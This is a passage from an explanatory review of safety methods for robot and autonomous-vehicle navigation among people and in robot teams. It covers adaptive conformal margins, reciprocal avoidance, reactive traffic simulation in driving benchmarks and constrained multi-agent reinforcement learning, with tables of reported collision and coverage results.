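During training, it also adjusts the penalty weight based on the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes instead of all episodes, so a few disastrous runs still affect the weight when most runs go well.

Li and colleagues tested both their own policy and the method of Yao and colleagues in new conditions. People crossed the robot's route at about 1.8 m/s, merged into a narrow stream, or sped up partway through the run.

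| Conditions | Yao and colleagues' method | Worst-case training, circles | Worst-case training, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 26.80% | 25.52% | 21.36% |
| Merging | 19.92% | 15.20% | 13.28% |
| Speeding up | 30.08% | 25.12% | 24.32% |

*Collision rates, from Li and colleagues. "Worst-case training" is the version based on the worst 5% of episodes.*

In these tests, Yao and colleagues' method had a collision rate of 2.72% under its training conditions and about ten times that in crossing traffic. The ellipses helped most in crossing traffic, where people moved in a consistent direction. When people changed speed, the ellipses made little difference, and most of the improvement came from the new training method.

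These methods differ in what they guarantee, and none of the guarantees rules out a collision on a particular run.

| Method | Long-run guarantee | Main condition | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Share of prediction errors within the margin | Margins can grow as needed | Simulated crowds of 20 |
| Guo and colleagues | Share of steps too close to a person | Few untracked people and few steps without a certified action | Simulated crowds of 4 to 12 |
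| Wu and colleagues | Frequency and average cost of violations | An action that passes the check always exists | Four control problems without people |
| Li and colleagues | None once the margin reaches its 1-metre cap | – | Simulated crowds of 20 |

*What each adaptive method guarantees and where its designers tested it.*

### Lasting changes and first surprises

Li and colleagues also measured how well the margins kept up during a run. The target was 90% coverage.

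| Time into the run | Circles: coverage | Circles: area | Ellipses: coverage | Ellipses: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 88.0% | 0.10 m² | 88.4% | 0.09 m² |
| 10 s | 52.3% | 1.07 m² | 74.0% | 0.56 m² |
| 20 s | 91.4% | 2.06 m² | 89.7% | 0.45 m² |

*Margins for predictions one step ahead in crossing traffic, from Li and colleagues.*

Ten seconds into the run, the circular margins missed almost half of the true positions, even though their area had grown tenfold. Coverage later recovered, but the average run that reached the goal took less than 20 seconds, so the recovery came too late for many robots. Averaged over the whole run, the circles covered 76.7% of positions and the ellipses 81.4%.

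Adaptive margins therefore work best when a change lasts and the robot has time to observe several misses before anyone gets close. For example, a predictor trained on slow walkers may keep underestimating the speed of fast ones. In one of Yao and colleagues' runs, the margins around two fast pedestrians grew much larger, and the robot escaped through the gap between them. A change that leaves the prediction errors small, like the switch to the social force model, doesn't require a wider margin.

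The margin grows too late to help with a person's first sudden move. Suppose someone walking at 1 m/s speeds up to 2 m/s just after the robot has predicted their position half a second ahead. The prediction is wrong by half a metre, but the robot can't measure that error until the half second is over. By then, a predictor that uses the person's latest velocity is already using the new speed, so the extra room helps only if the person keeps changing speed.

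Detecting the change with a statistical test doesn't remove this delay. Liang and colleagues compare a batch of new errors with the calibration errors and switch to adaptive margins if the two differ too much, but the robot has to collect the batch first.

Alternatively, a robot can start with a wide margin. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) keeps the margin at its maximum while data are scarce and narrows it later. Dixit and colleagues point out that limits on acceleration also limit the prediction error over one step, so a margin based on that limit covers even the first unexpected movement. But a robot that always kept such a margin would be planning for the worst case again.

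## Pedestrians and drivers who react to the machine

A safety margin based on past prediction errors can fail even when people's habits stay the same, because the robot can change what they do. Someone who would have walked straight on may slow down, step aside or hurry past when the robot approaches.

A robot that plans as if nobody will give way may find no safe path through a crowd. If it plans as if everybody will, it may hit someone who doesn't. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, a policy trained among people who avoided the robot hit someone in 49.52% of runs among people who ignored it.

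### When the plan changes the prediction

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the problem with a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian's next position depends on four things:

next position = f(present position, car's position, car's action, pedestrian's intention)

Because the two middle terms have an effect, a designer can't measure prediction errors once and use the resulting margin with any plan. People who cross in front of a slow car may wait if the car accelerates. Errors recorded with the slow car then come from a different distribution than errors with the accelerating car, so the two sets aren't exchangeable and the proof behind conformal prediction doesn't apply.

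Recording people with the robot present doesn't fully solve this, because the prediction errors still depend on the plan the robot was following. Suppose a robot passes people at a distance of 2 metres and its predictions are nearly always within 0.3 metres. If the planner uses 0.3 metres as its safety margin, it lets the robot pass much closer. People then jump aside and the predictions are wrong by 0.7 metres, so the margin that was correct for the old plan is too small for the new plan it produced.

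### The freezing robot problem

A planner can ignore people's reactions and keep the robot away from everywhere they are likely to go. But once the surroundings are complex enough, as can happen in a dense crowd, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

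Wide margins make freezing more likely, and better prediction won't necessarily prevent it. Trautman and Krause write in their abstract that freezing has little to do with the individual predictions or their uncertainty. For example, five people, each half a metre wide, might walk side by side down a 4-metre-wide corridor with gaps of 0.3 metres between them while a robot, also half a metre wide, comes the other way. Even if the robot knows exactly where each person would walk if it weren't there, it can't fit through any gap.

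People in that corridor would make room for another person. If two neighbours each moved 15 cm away from the other, the gap between them would be 60 cm and the robot could pass. The robot wrongly predicts each person's path as if the robot weren't there.

In *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues argue that a robot can avoid freezing by anticipating this cooperation. Their model, interacting Gaussian processes, predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. It gives a low probability to any combination of paths that brings two of them too close together. A path through the crowd can therefore be rated likely if the people beside it would probably make room, but a robot that takes it depends on them to do so.

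### Sharing the correction

Reciprocal avoidance assumes that others will make a specific share of the correction needed to avoid a collision. In its best-known form, ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), each party makes half of that correction.

ORCA starts from the velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that lead to a collision if nobody changes course. It finds u, the smallest change in the relative velocity of two agents that would prevent a collision within a chosen time. Each agent is responsible for half of that change, so the robot's new velocity v must satisfy

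(v − v_now − u/2) · n ≥ 0

where v_now is its present velocity and n is the direction of u. The formula rules out every velocity that would contribute less than half of the correction. With several people nearby, the robot has one such rule for each of them, and it picks the allowed velocity closest to the one it would prefer.

Suppose a robot and a person 4 metres apart are walking straight at each other at 1 m/s each, and their centres must stay at least 0.8 metres apart. Their relative velocity must change by at least 0.4 m/s, almost all of it sideways. If each contributes 0.2 m/s in opposite directions, they pass with their centres 0.8 metres apart. Splitting the change also prevents them from both stepping fully aside, both stepping back, and blocking each other again, as people often do.

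If the person keeps walking straight and the robot makes only its half of the correction, their centres come within about 0.4 metres of each other and they collide. In practice, the robot recalculates several times a second and makes half of the correction still needed each time, so with enough time and room it can make up most of the half the person didn't make. In a crowd it may have neither, because moving away from one person can bring it closer to another.

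In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran an ORCA robot among ten simulated people who also followed ORCA and reacted to the robot. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 99 of 100 runs. In Yao and colleagues' main tests, where 20 people ignored the robot, ORCA had a collision in 27.52% of runs. The crowds also differed in other ways, but the gap fits what one would expect when only the robot acts to prevent collisions with people.

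### Planning around simulated reactions

Huang and colleagues wanted margins that account for people's reactions without assuming a fixed share. Their robot simulates how people would respond to its plan and measures its prediction errors in that simulation.

A pretrained network predicts where everyone will be at five steps over the next 1.25 seconds. The robot plans a path as if these predictions were perfect. The program then simulates the crowd several times, with the robot following that path and the people reacting to it according to ORCA. It varies the people's goals so that their reactions differ.

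The program compares the network's predictions with what the simulated people did, and uses the errors to set a margin for each of the five steps. The robot then plans again, staying outside these margins.

The new plan may make people react differently, so the program simulates them again, recalculates the margins and makes another plan. It repeats this a set number of times before the robot moves. A penalty for departing from the previous plan makes the plans less likely to swing back and forth.

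Huang and colleagues compared this method with margins measured in advance in a crowd without a robot and with margins that the robot updated as it drove.

| Method | Success | Coverage | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 99% | – | 17.5 s |
| Margins measured without the robot | 99% | 85% | 11.4 s |
| Adaptive margins | 98% | 91% | 11.7 s |
| Interaction-aware margins | 98% | 93% | 11.1 s |

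*Results of 100 simulated runs among ten people, from Huang and colleagues. Coverage is how often all five predictions for a person were within the margins.*

The interaction-aware margins had the best coverage, and the robot was slightly faster with them than with the other margins. It wasn't measurably safer, since a difference of one run in 100 could easily be chance. When the robot replanned after every step instead of every five, adaptive margins had better coverage (96% against 90%), but the robot took longer to reach its goal (13.0 seconds against 11.3).

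Even the margins measured without the robot reached 85% coverage, above their target of at least 75%. The robot's presence made the predictions worse, but not by enough to push coverage below the target.

The test's main weakness is that ORCA controlled the people both in the robot's internal simulation and in the test itself, so the robot had an almost perfect model of how people would react. Huang and colleagues expect a larger gap between simulated and real people, and hadn't yet tested the method with real people. If real pedestrians were less willing to give way than ORCA's, the simulation could produce margins that are too small.

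The formal guarantee also rules nothing out at these settings, because adding up the 5% risk accepted for each of the 50 predictions (ten people over five steps) gives a limit of 250%. If the margins leave no possible path, the robot follows its last workable plan, and the guarantee lapses if the robot does so for more than five steps.

### Does repetition settle down?

The guarantee also requires the repeated planning to converge, so that the final plan causes the same behaviour as the plan before it. Huang and colleagues assume this without proving it. In their tests, one, three and ten rounds all gave 93% coverage and nearly the same success rate. They think one round was enough because the simulated people closely matched the people in the test.

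Repetition could also make the margin alternate between wide and narrow. When the margin is wide, the robot keeps its distance, so people barely react and the errors are small. Small errors lead to a narrow margin, so the robot passes close by and people jump aside. This makes the errors large, and the margin widens again.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues worked out conditions that prevent this. Their agent carries out each plan many times, measures the errors, and then updates both margin and plan. Before using a new plan, it adds an allowance for how much the change of plan could alter people's behaviour. If q is the margin that the latest errors call for, the new margin must satisfy

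new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|

Here κ measures the strength of the feedback. If κ is 0.25, changing the margin by a metre changes the plan enough to move people by at most 25 cm. Suppose the old margin is 2 metres and the latest errors call for only 1 metre. The smallest margin that satisfies the rule is

(1 + 0.25 × 2) / (1 + 0.25) = 1.2 metres

The margin shrinks by 0.8 metres, which could shift people by up to 0.2 metres, and the extra 0.2 metres covers that shift.

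If κ is below 1, the first margin was safe, and the planner can find a path, each new plan meets its safety target with high probability. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove convergence for κ below 1/3 if a stable margin exists and the agent collects more and more data.

They tested this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who was always pushed away from it, and deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. With 1,000 runs per round and a 90% coverage target, their margins shrank from a cautious starting value and covered the pedestrian's path throughout. When they used q directly, without the allowance, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had settled. Margins fixed at their first value also had almost no coverage.

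A second test placed one drone among five others. All the methods, including those without the allowance, avoided every collision, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and changed their behaviour little between rounds. This test used κ = 0.6, which is too high for the convergence proof to apply, but the margin still shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre.

The hardest condition to meet outside a simulator is the limit on how strongly people react, which requires that a small change in the plan cause only a small change in behaviour. But a pedestrian at the kerb may wait for a car at 30 km/h and step out in front of one at 28 km/h. Covering such decisions would make κ very large, and the method would no longer provide a usable margin. The agent also needs to start with a safe margin and run each plan hundreds of times.

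### Learning to rely on others

A policy that learns by trial and error doesn't need an explicit model of how people react. It learns from the reactions it encounters in training and can come to depend on them.

Yao and colleagues report in an appendix that they trained their policy in two kinds of crowd. In one, people avoided each other but ignored the robot, as in the main experiments. In the other, people avoided the robot too. The researchers then tested each trained policy in both kinds of crowd.

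| People in the test | Trained with people who ignore the robot | Trained with people who avoid the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the robot | 2.93% | 49.52% |
| Avoid the robot | 0.08% | 0.93% |

*Collision rates, from Yao and colleagues.*

Testing the policies only among people who avoid the robot would have made both look safe. Their results differed by less than one percentage point in that setting, but one policy collided in half its runs once people stopped giving way.

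This happens because of the reward values. In these experiments, a collision subtracts 20 units from the reward and each metre of progress towards the goal adds 2. Suppose that cutting in front of someone instead of waiting gains the robot half a metre, which adds 1 unit. Ignoring everything else, cutting in gives a higher expected reward than waiting if it causes a collision less than once in 20 attempts.

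| People's behaviour | Collisions per attempt | Average value of cutting in |
|---|---|---|
| They step aside | 1 in 100 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| They ignore the robot | 1 in 2 | 1 − 10 = −9 |

*An invented example using the rewards of Yao and colleagues.*

In the first crowd, training makes cutting in more common. The policy never needs to learn to brake late or swerve, because the people do it instead. Measuring cost separately from reward doesn't prevent this, because the cost in these experiments depends on how far the robot intrudes into the space around people, and people also reduce that intrusion by stepping aside. The policy can therefore stay within its cost limit during training and still be dangerous elsewhere.

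Policies trained among people who ignore the robot did better in both tests. They learn to do all the avoiding themselves, so they don't depend on people making way. Yao and colleagues recommend this training because real crowds contain both people who react to the robot and people who ignore it, although they tested only crowds in which everyone reacted or no one did.

Their crowd was also sparse, with about one person per 7 square metres, so a robot that expected no one to make way could usually go around. In the packed corridor, a robot with the same policy might freeze. These results therefore don't contradict Trautman and Krause, who were concerned with crowds that the robot can't get through unless others move.

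### Three kinds of simulated traffic

Drivers depend on each other's reactions too, especially when they merge. A driver who wants to change lanes may edge towards the next lane so that the car behind slows down and opens a gap. To see whether an automated planner can do this safely, researchers need a closed-loop test, in which the planner's actions determine the situations it meets next. The result depends on how the simulated drivers respond.

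The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay a recording, so that every other car repeats what it did in real life, whatever the agent does. If the agent brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may drive into it. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, point out that the agent may also exploit the recording by learning to wait for a gap that is certain to appear, instead of negotiating for one.

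In rule-following traffic, cars adjust their speed by a formula. The usual one is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ its driver's desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the desired gap, which grows with the car's speed and with how fast it is closing in. The formula includes only the car ahead, so a car trying to merge from the next lane has no effect until it counts as the car ahead. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, warn that such passive traffic can hide a planner's weaknesses and distort rankings.

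nuPlan, a widely used simulator based on real driving data, offers both kinds of traffic. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), its pedestrians and cyclists never react, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. A planner's score in nuPlan's "reactive" mode therefore reflects only how other vehicles respond.

In the third kind, learned traffic, a neural network trained on recordings controls the other cars. These cars can respond to the agent from any direction, for example by moving over or letting it in.

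### How the traffic changes the scores

The choice between recorded and rule-following traffic matters when testing planners that learned by imitating recorded driving. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such planner, Diffusion-Planner, scored 89.87 out of 100 in recorded traffic and 82.80 in rule-following traffic. *CaRL* (2025) attributes this kind of drop to planners having learned in traffic that didn't react. The CaRL planner, which learned by trial and error in simulation, scored 91.3 in recorded traffic and 90.6 in rule-following traffic.

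In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-following cars with learned ones and ran eight planners and a replayed human drive in both kinds of traffic. The results changed most in a set of hard scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested planners on these scenes, using a different learned traffic model, SMART.

| Planner | Rule-following, Peng | Learned, nuPlan-R | Rule-following, Distelzweig | Learned, SMART |
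|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 | 75.19 | 73.99 |
| PDM-Hybrid (mostly rules) | 76.07 | 67.44 | 76.07 | 72.15 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.34 | 73.41 | 61.61 | 57.50 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 | 69.22 | 63.09 |
| Replayed human drive | 68.80 | 85.85 | not tested | not tested |

*Scores in hard scenes, from Peng and colleagues and Distelzweig and colleagues. The score combines collisions, progress, comfort and other measures.*

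PDM-Closed proposes several paths along its lane, simulates each one and picks the best. It assumes every other car will keep its current velocity. This works well around cars that stay in the middle of their lanes and change speed smoothly, but less well around cars that cut in or move over. In nuPlan-R's traffic, its score fell from 75.19 to 67.33, behind both learned planners in the table.

The replayed human drive's score rose by 17 points, although the replayed car did the same thing each time. A replay can't adapt, so it does badly when rule-based simulated cars depart from what the real ones did. Its higher score suggests that nuPlan-R's cars behave more like the real ones. This similarity is partly by design, because only the cars most involved with the agent react and the rest follow the recording.

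With SMART traffic, however, the two learned planners lost points, and both rule-based planners stayed ahead of them. A planner's rank can therefore depend on which network drives the other cars, so "learned traffic" is not a single standard of realism. The results may differ because nuPlan-R keeps more of the original scene, which suits planners that learned to imitate recordings. The hard scenes also put PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, because they were chosen for its poor performance on them.

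Some of the changes may come from the scoring. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) argue that a good driver may have to leave the recorded path when traffic reacts, and that some measures penalise any departure from it. In 150 scenes from another simulator, their controller averaged 0.04 percentage points lower than the replayed human on sixteen rules about safety and traffic law, but was 10.1 points lower on two rules tied to the recorded path. They think this penalty explains part of the shift in planners' scores, but it can't easily explain why the same learned planners gained in one kind of learned traffic and lost in the other.

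### Judging whether a driver will yield

Distelzweig and colleagues also built a planner, BIBeR, that allows for other drivers' reactions but relies on them less when they don't behave as expected. It starts with several possible paths for each car, including its own, and a probability for each path. Every car in turn then shifts probability towards the paths that work best given what the others will probably do. BIBeR repeats this ten times. In each round, it multiplies the weight of a path by

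e^(confidence × reward)

where the reward is lower for paths that lead to a collision or a near miss. The confidence, between 0 and 1, is the estimated probability that BIBeR's prediction for that driver fits the observed motion better than a prediction without any interaction.

For example, suppose the agent wants to move in front of another car. The original prediction is a 70% chance that the other driver will keep going and a 30% chance that they will slow down. Keeping going would cause a collision, so its reward is −2, while slowing down has a reward of 0.

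| Confidence | Keeps going | Slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 39% |
| 1 | 24% | 76% |

*A worked example of one round.*

At full confidence, the agent predicts that the driver will yield. If the driver has been ignoring it, the confidence falls and the agent returns to the cautious prediction. BIBeR can therefore adjust to each driver it meets, unlike the policy trained among obliging pedestrians. But it has to observe some of the driver's behaviour first, so its prediction can still be wrong when a driver who has been yielding suddenly stops doing so.

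In 30 lane-change scenes with SMART traffic, BIBeR scored 70.03, while a planner that chose from the same paths for the agent but ignored interaction scored 63.40. In routine scenes, BIBeR did slightly worse than that planner (86.50 against 89.50 in one set), so modelling reactions seems to help mainly when the agent needs someone to make room. The confidence estimate improved the time-to-collision score, particularly in the lane-change scenes.

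In lane-change scenes with rule-following traffic, a version of BIBeR adapted to that traffic scored 84.53, and the planner that ignored interaction scored 84.07. A planner can gain little from predicting the responses of cars that can't respond to a neighbour.

### Training in mixed traffic

Yadav and Meisen varied the traffic used in training, rather than in testing, and compared the results. Their network predicts a path for the agent, which follows the first part before the network predicts again. They trained it with recorded cars, with cars whose learned behavior reacted to the agent, or with about half of each.

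| Training traffic | New path every 2 s | Every 1 s | Every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 2.38% | 2.24% | 3.08% |
| Reactive | 2.24% | 2.10% | 3.35% |
| Half of each | 2.18% | 2.00% | 3.10% |

*Collision rates over six seconds of city driving, from Yadav and Meisen.*

The mixture did best at four of the six intervals tested, but only by small amounts. At one second, its advantage over purely reactive traffic was 0.10 percentage points, less than the typical variation between training runs (about 0.15). At half a second, recorded traffic was slightly better.

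The differences were larger at particular times than on average. Training in reactive traffic reduced collisions in the first second by more than 23% compared with training in recorded traffic, but recorded traffic gave better results in the last two seconds. Yadav and Meisen suggest that their simulated drivers became passive or drifted off course after a few seconds, while the recorded ones stayed assertive. If so, the agent faced the same problem as a robot trained among people who always step aside, and the recorded cars helped because they didn't give way.

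Training the network on the results of its own mistakes affected the collision rate more than the kind of traffic did. A version trained only on fixed recordings, without carrying out its own predictions, had a collision rate of 2.74% at the one-second interval, compared with 2.00% for the mixture. At a busy junction in Frankfurt, the rates were 10.13% and 2.08%.

Yadav and Meisen tested only on recorded traffic so that errors in their simulated drivers wouldn't affect the scores. The comparison is fair in that respect, but it measures how well the agent copes with cars that never respond to it. It can't show whether training in reactive traffic makes the agent better at merging when another driver might let it in.

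## Robot teams that learn under shared safety limits

When a whole team of robots learns together, every robot is a moving hazard for the others, and its habits can change within hours.

Unlike strangers, robots on the same team can be trained together to avoid collisions. Several methods do this, and some have worked in simulated teams of 96 or 1,000 robots. But the proofs for these methods cover idealised versions of the algorithms, and there is very little evidence about what happens when such a team meets a robot or person that didn't train with it.

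### Two robots and one corridor

Suppose an eastbound and a westbound robot reach opposite ends of a corridor that fits only one of them. Each independently enters with probability one half and otherwise waits.

| | Westbound goes | Westbound waits |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound goes | Collision (25%) | Eastbound passes (25%) |
| Eastbound waits | Westbound passes (25%) | Both wait (25%) |

*The four equally likely outcomes.*

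Making both robots more cautious doesn't solve the problem. If each independently goes with probability p, they collide with probability p² and both wait with probability (1 − p)². At p = 0.1, they collide only 1% of the time, but both wait 81% of the time. Exactly one robot gets through with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half.

The pair does much better if the eastbound robot always goes and the westbound one always waits. But "always go" is safe only because the other robot always waits, so nobody can judge either policy by itself.

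Robots that learn separately may not reach this arrangement. Suppose a robot scores 1 for getting through the corridor, −3 for a collision and 0 for waiting. Against a partner that goes half the time, going scores −1 on average, so waiting is better. If both robots switch to waiting, the corridor is always free and going scores 1. If both then switch to going, they collide every time. Real algorithms change a policy only slightly at each update, which makes these swings smaller, but each robot still learns from data about a partner that has since changed.

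### The constrained Markov game

The constrained Markov game extends the constrained Markov decision process to several learners. In the version that Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, set out, each robot i picks an action aⁱ from its own policy. The state s and the joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ) determine a reward R that all the robots share, as well as the probabilities of the next state. Each robot also has its own cost Cⁱ and its own limit dⁱ. The problem is to find the policies that solve

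maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ Cⁱ(sₜ, aₜⁱ) ] ≤ dⁱ for every robot i

A robot's cost at each step depends only on the state and its own action, but its later costs depend on the whole team because all the robots' actions affect the next state. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. This may not immediately put other cars at risk of hitting a pedestrian, but it disrupts traffic, which can soon become dangerous.

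A limit can also apply to the whole team. If three robots carry a table and it hits a wall, they share one cost C(s, a). That number measures how bad the violation was, but not how much each robot contributed to it.

Because the robots share a reward, this model suits a fleet with one owner better than robots from competing companies. The robots also choose independently once they know the state, which matters when limits conflict. Kushwaha and colleagues note that even a single agent may need a partly random policy to satisfy several constraints. Suppose neither robot in the corridor may wait in more than half of its encounters. Always letting the eastbound robot go first breaks the westbound robot's limit, and if each robot tosses its own coin, both will sometimes go and collide. They need a signal that both can observe, such as a clock that gives each direction alternate minutes.

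### Updating one robot at a time

Gu and colleagues introduced two algorithms for these games, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MACPO as the first safe multi-agent algorithm that learns without a model of its surroundings. MACPO builds on the single-agent algorithm CPO.

In both algorithms, the robots update their policies one at a time, in a random order that changes each round. Each robot takes into account the new policies of those before it. In the corridor, suppose the westbound robot updates first and lowers its probability of entering from 50% to 20%. The eastbound robot now scores 0.2 on average by entering (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3), so it learns to enter more often. Waiting then becomes even better for the westbound robot, and eventually the eastbound robot goes while the westbound robot waits.

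The safety guarantee for MACPO rests on a bound for each robot's cost after an update:

new cost ≤ old cost + predicted effect of its own change + ν × total change in all the robots' policies

KL divergence measures how much a policy changes by comparing its new action probabilities with the old ones. Each robot may choose only a policy that keeps the safety bound within its limit. Changes by robots that update earlier use up part of the margin, so later robots have less room to change their policies.

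Gu and colleagues prove that if the robots follow this procedure exactly, the team's expected reward never falls and every robot stays within its limits after every update. The guarantee can hold from the start only if the first policies are already safe, and it covers only average cost.

The procedure would be extremely slow. The constant ν is 4γA/(1 − γ)², where A is the most a single action can change the expected cost. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600. If a robot is one unit of cost below its limit, the total change across all policies must stay below about 0.000025. In the corridor, one robot could raise its chance of going from 50% to about 50.4%, but only if the other kept its policy unchanged.

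The practical version of MACPO therefore drops the ν term and limits the average change in policy over the states that the robots visit. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes each update as a small optimisation problem, using linear estimates of how reward and cost will change. If these estimates lead to a policy that breaks a limit, the robot takes a recovery step, as in CPO.

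MAPPO-Lagrangian is simpler and needs less computation. Each robot subtracts a weighted cost from its reward, as in single-agent Lagrangian learning, so the limits are softer. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) points out that neither practical version keeps the full guarantee, because both rely on samples and approximations.

Gu and colleagues tested the algorithms by dividing control of simulated robots among several learners. In one task, the learners controlled different legs of an ant-like robot, and in another they controlled parts of two arms that fit a peg into a hole. Entering fixed unsafe areas incurred a cost. Both algorithms started training with unsafe policies but reduced this cost to almost zero. Three algorithms that ignored cost kept violating the limits, though one of them, HAPPO, earned the highest reward on every task.

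These results show that several learners can coordinate to stay within limits. But the unsafe areas didn't move, and the learners were parts of a connected machine or of two arms working together, so the tests provide little evidence about separate robots crossing each other's paths.

### Larger teams with local information

*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) uses a graph neural network to handle a varying number of robots, which a network with a fixed number of inputs can't do. The method, SS-MARL, treats each robot as a point in a graph and connects it to whatever is within range. The robot receives a message along each connection, weights the messages by importance and adds them up, so the same network works with two neighbours or ten. Repeating this several times brings in information from robots further away.

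SS-MARL uses constrained updates similar to MACPO's but can recover when a policy breaks several limits at once. Its recovery step gives more weight to the limits that the policy exceeds by more. If a policy exceeds one limit by 1 and another by 3, the second limit gets about 88% of the weight.

Du and colleagues tested robots that had to reach separate goals without hitting each other or fixed obstacles. They compared SS-MARL with InforMARL and a version of MACPO with memory. InforMARL uses a graph network, as SS-MARL does, but discourages collisions only by subtracting a penalty from the reward.

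| Robots | SS-MARL, one shared policy | SS-MARL, separate policies | InforMARL | MACPO, one shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% / 2.1 | 100% / 3.9 | 98% / 3.9 | 87% / 7.7 |
| 6 | 93% / 4.1 | 38% / 6.5 | 52% / 11.7 | 0% / 23.5 |
| 9 | 3% / 7.0 | 0% / 8.5 | 0% / 14.0 | 0% / 38.2 |

*Success rate / average collision cost over 100 test runs, from Du and colleagues. A run succeeded if every robot reached its goal, even after collisions.*

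MACPO did worst even though its policies could observe the whole scene and those of SS-MARL and InforMARL had only local information. SS-MARL did much better when the robots shared one policy, probably because each robot's experience then trained all of them.

With three robots, SS-MARL succeeded in every run but still averaged about two collisions per run. This was within the training limit of one collision per robot. The collision figures in the table appear to be team totals, which would put SS-MARL at 0.7 to 0.8 per robot.

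Du and colleagues then tested the policy trained with three robots in teams of up to 96. The success rate stayed above 90%, with fewer than five collisions per robot. Teams of nine had a success rate of only 3%, but the robots in the scaling tests had 200 steps to reach their goals instead of 100. The floor also grew with the number of robots, so the space per robot stayed about the same. The tests show that the policy works on a larger floor, but they didn't cover denser crowds. An average of nearly five collisions per robot would also mean hundreds in a single run with 96 robots.

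Physical trials with three and six small wheeled vehicles had no collisions. A motion-capture system supplied their exact positions, so the trials didn't test whether the vehicles could detect each other.

Robots may also have to exchange information while they train. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces how much each learner has to reveal. A learner sends its exact policy parameters and penalty weight only to its direct neighbours. It estimates the other learners' values and updates those estimates using its neighbours' estimates.

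Each learner still needs other information from further away. In the test by Dai and colleagues, it used states and actions from up to two connections away and rewards from up to three. The 25 wireless transmitters in the test formed a five-by-five grid, with diagonal neighbours also connected. Three connections therefore cover the whole grid from the centre and 16 of the 25 transmitters from a corner, so the test can't show how well the method works when most of the team is out of reach. Each learner also stores estimates for the entire team, which takes more memory as the team grows.

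The transmitters had to send as many packets as possible while each stayed within its own transmission limit. The method delivered more packets than MAPPO-Lagrangian and got back within the limits sooner. But Dai and colleagues note that their convergence proof doesn't show that the final policies obey the limits. Nothing in this test moved or could collide, so the results don't show whether the method helps robots avoid each other.

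### Aiming for no violations at any step

All of these algorithms limit average cost. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, aim for the stricter goal that no robot ever comes too close to a teammate or an obstacle. Their method learns a barrier function h, like the ones in shields for robot arms, together with a policy that should keep it from falling too fast. For each robot, the rule is roughly

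effect of its own motion on h + effect of its neighbours' motion on h ≥ −αh

A robot arm's shield can't control how nearby objects move, but in GCBF+ a robot's neighbours also follow the learned policy, so the robot can rely on them to do part of the avoiding. When a robot's barrier breaks the rule during training, the program adjusts the neighbours' behaviour as well as the robot's own. This resembles reciprocal avoidance, except that the robots learn how to divide the correction instead of always making half each.

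One barrier function h can serve a team of any size. Only a limited number of robots fit within a robot's sensing range without colliding, and a neighbour's influence on h shrinks to zero at the edge of that range. If the rule holds in every possible neighbourhood, it holds for every robot in a team of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a team never has a collision if it starts in the safe set.

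The proof requires a barrier that obeys the rule everywhere, but training checks only sampled situations. For each sample, the program computes safe commands for the whole team at once, changing the commands of a simple goal-seeking controller as little as possible. Each robot's network then learns to reproduce that robot's command using only local information. To decide which situations to label as safe, the program runs the current policy forward for a limited time and checks for collisions. The learned barrier is therefore only a candidate, and no shield corrects the robots' commands after training.

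Zhang and colleagues trained their method with eight robots and tested it with over 1,000. In crowded two-dimensional scenes with obstacles, the success rate was over 95%, compared with about 20% for an earlier version of the method. For robots that are harder to control, such as drones, it was over 55%, compared with less than 10%. Success requires finishing the task as well as avoiding collisions, so these figures aren't collision rates. Still, they fall well short of the certainty that the proof would give for a perfect barrier. In a physical test, eight small Crazyflie drones exchanged positions without colliding.

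Def-MARL, which the same group at MIT published in 2025, also aims for zero violations but uses neither a barrier function nor a penalty weight, which could only rise with a limit of zero. It sets a ceiling z on the cost of the task, such as the time or energy it takes, and trains the policy to

minimise the larger of (worst future violation) and (task cost − z)

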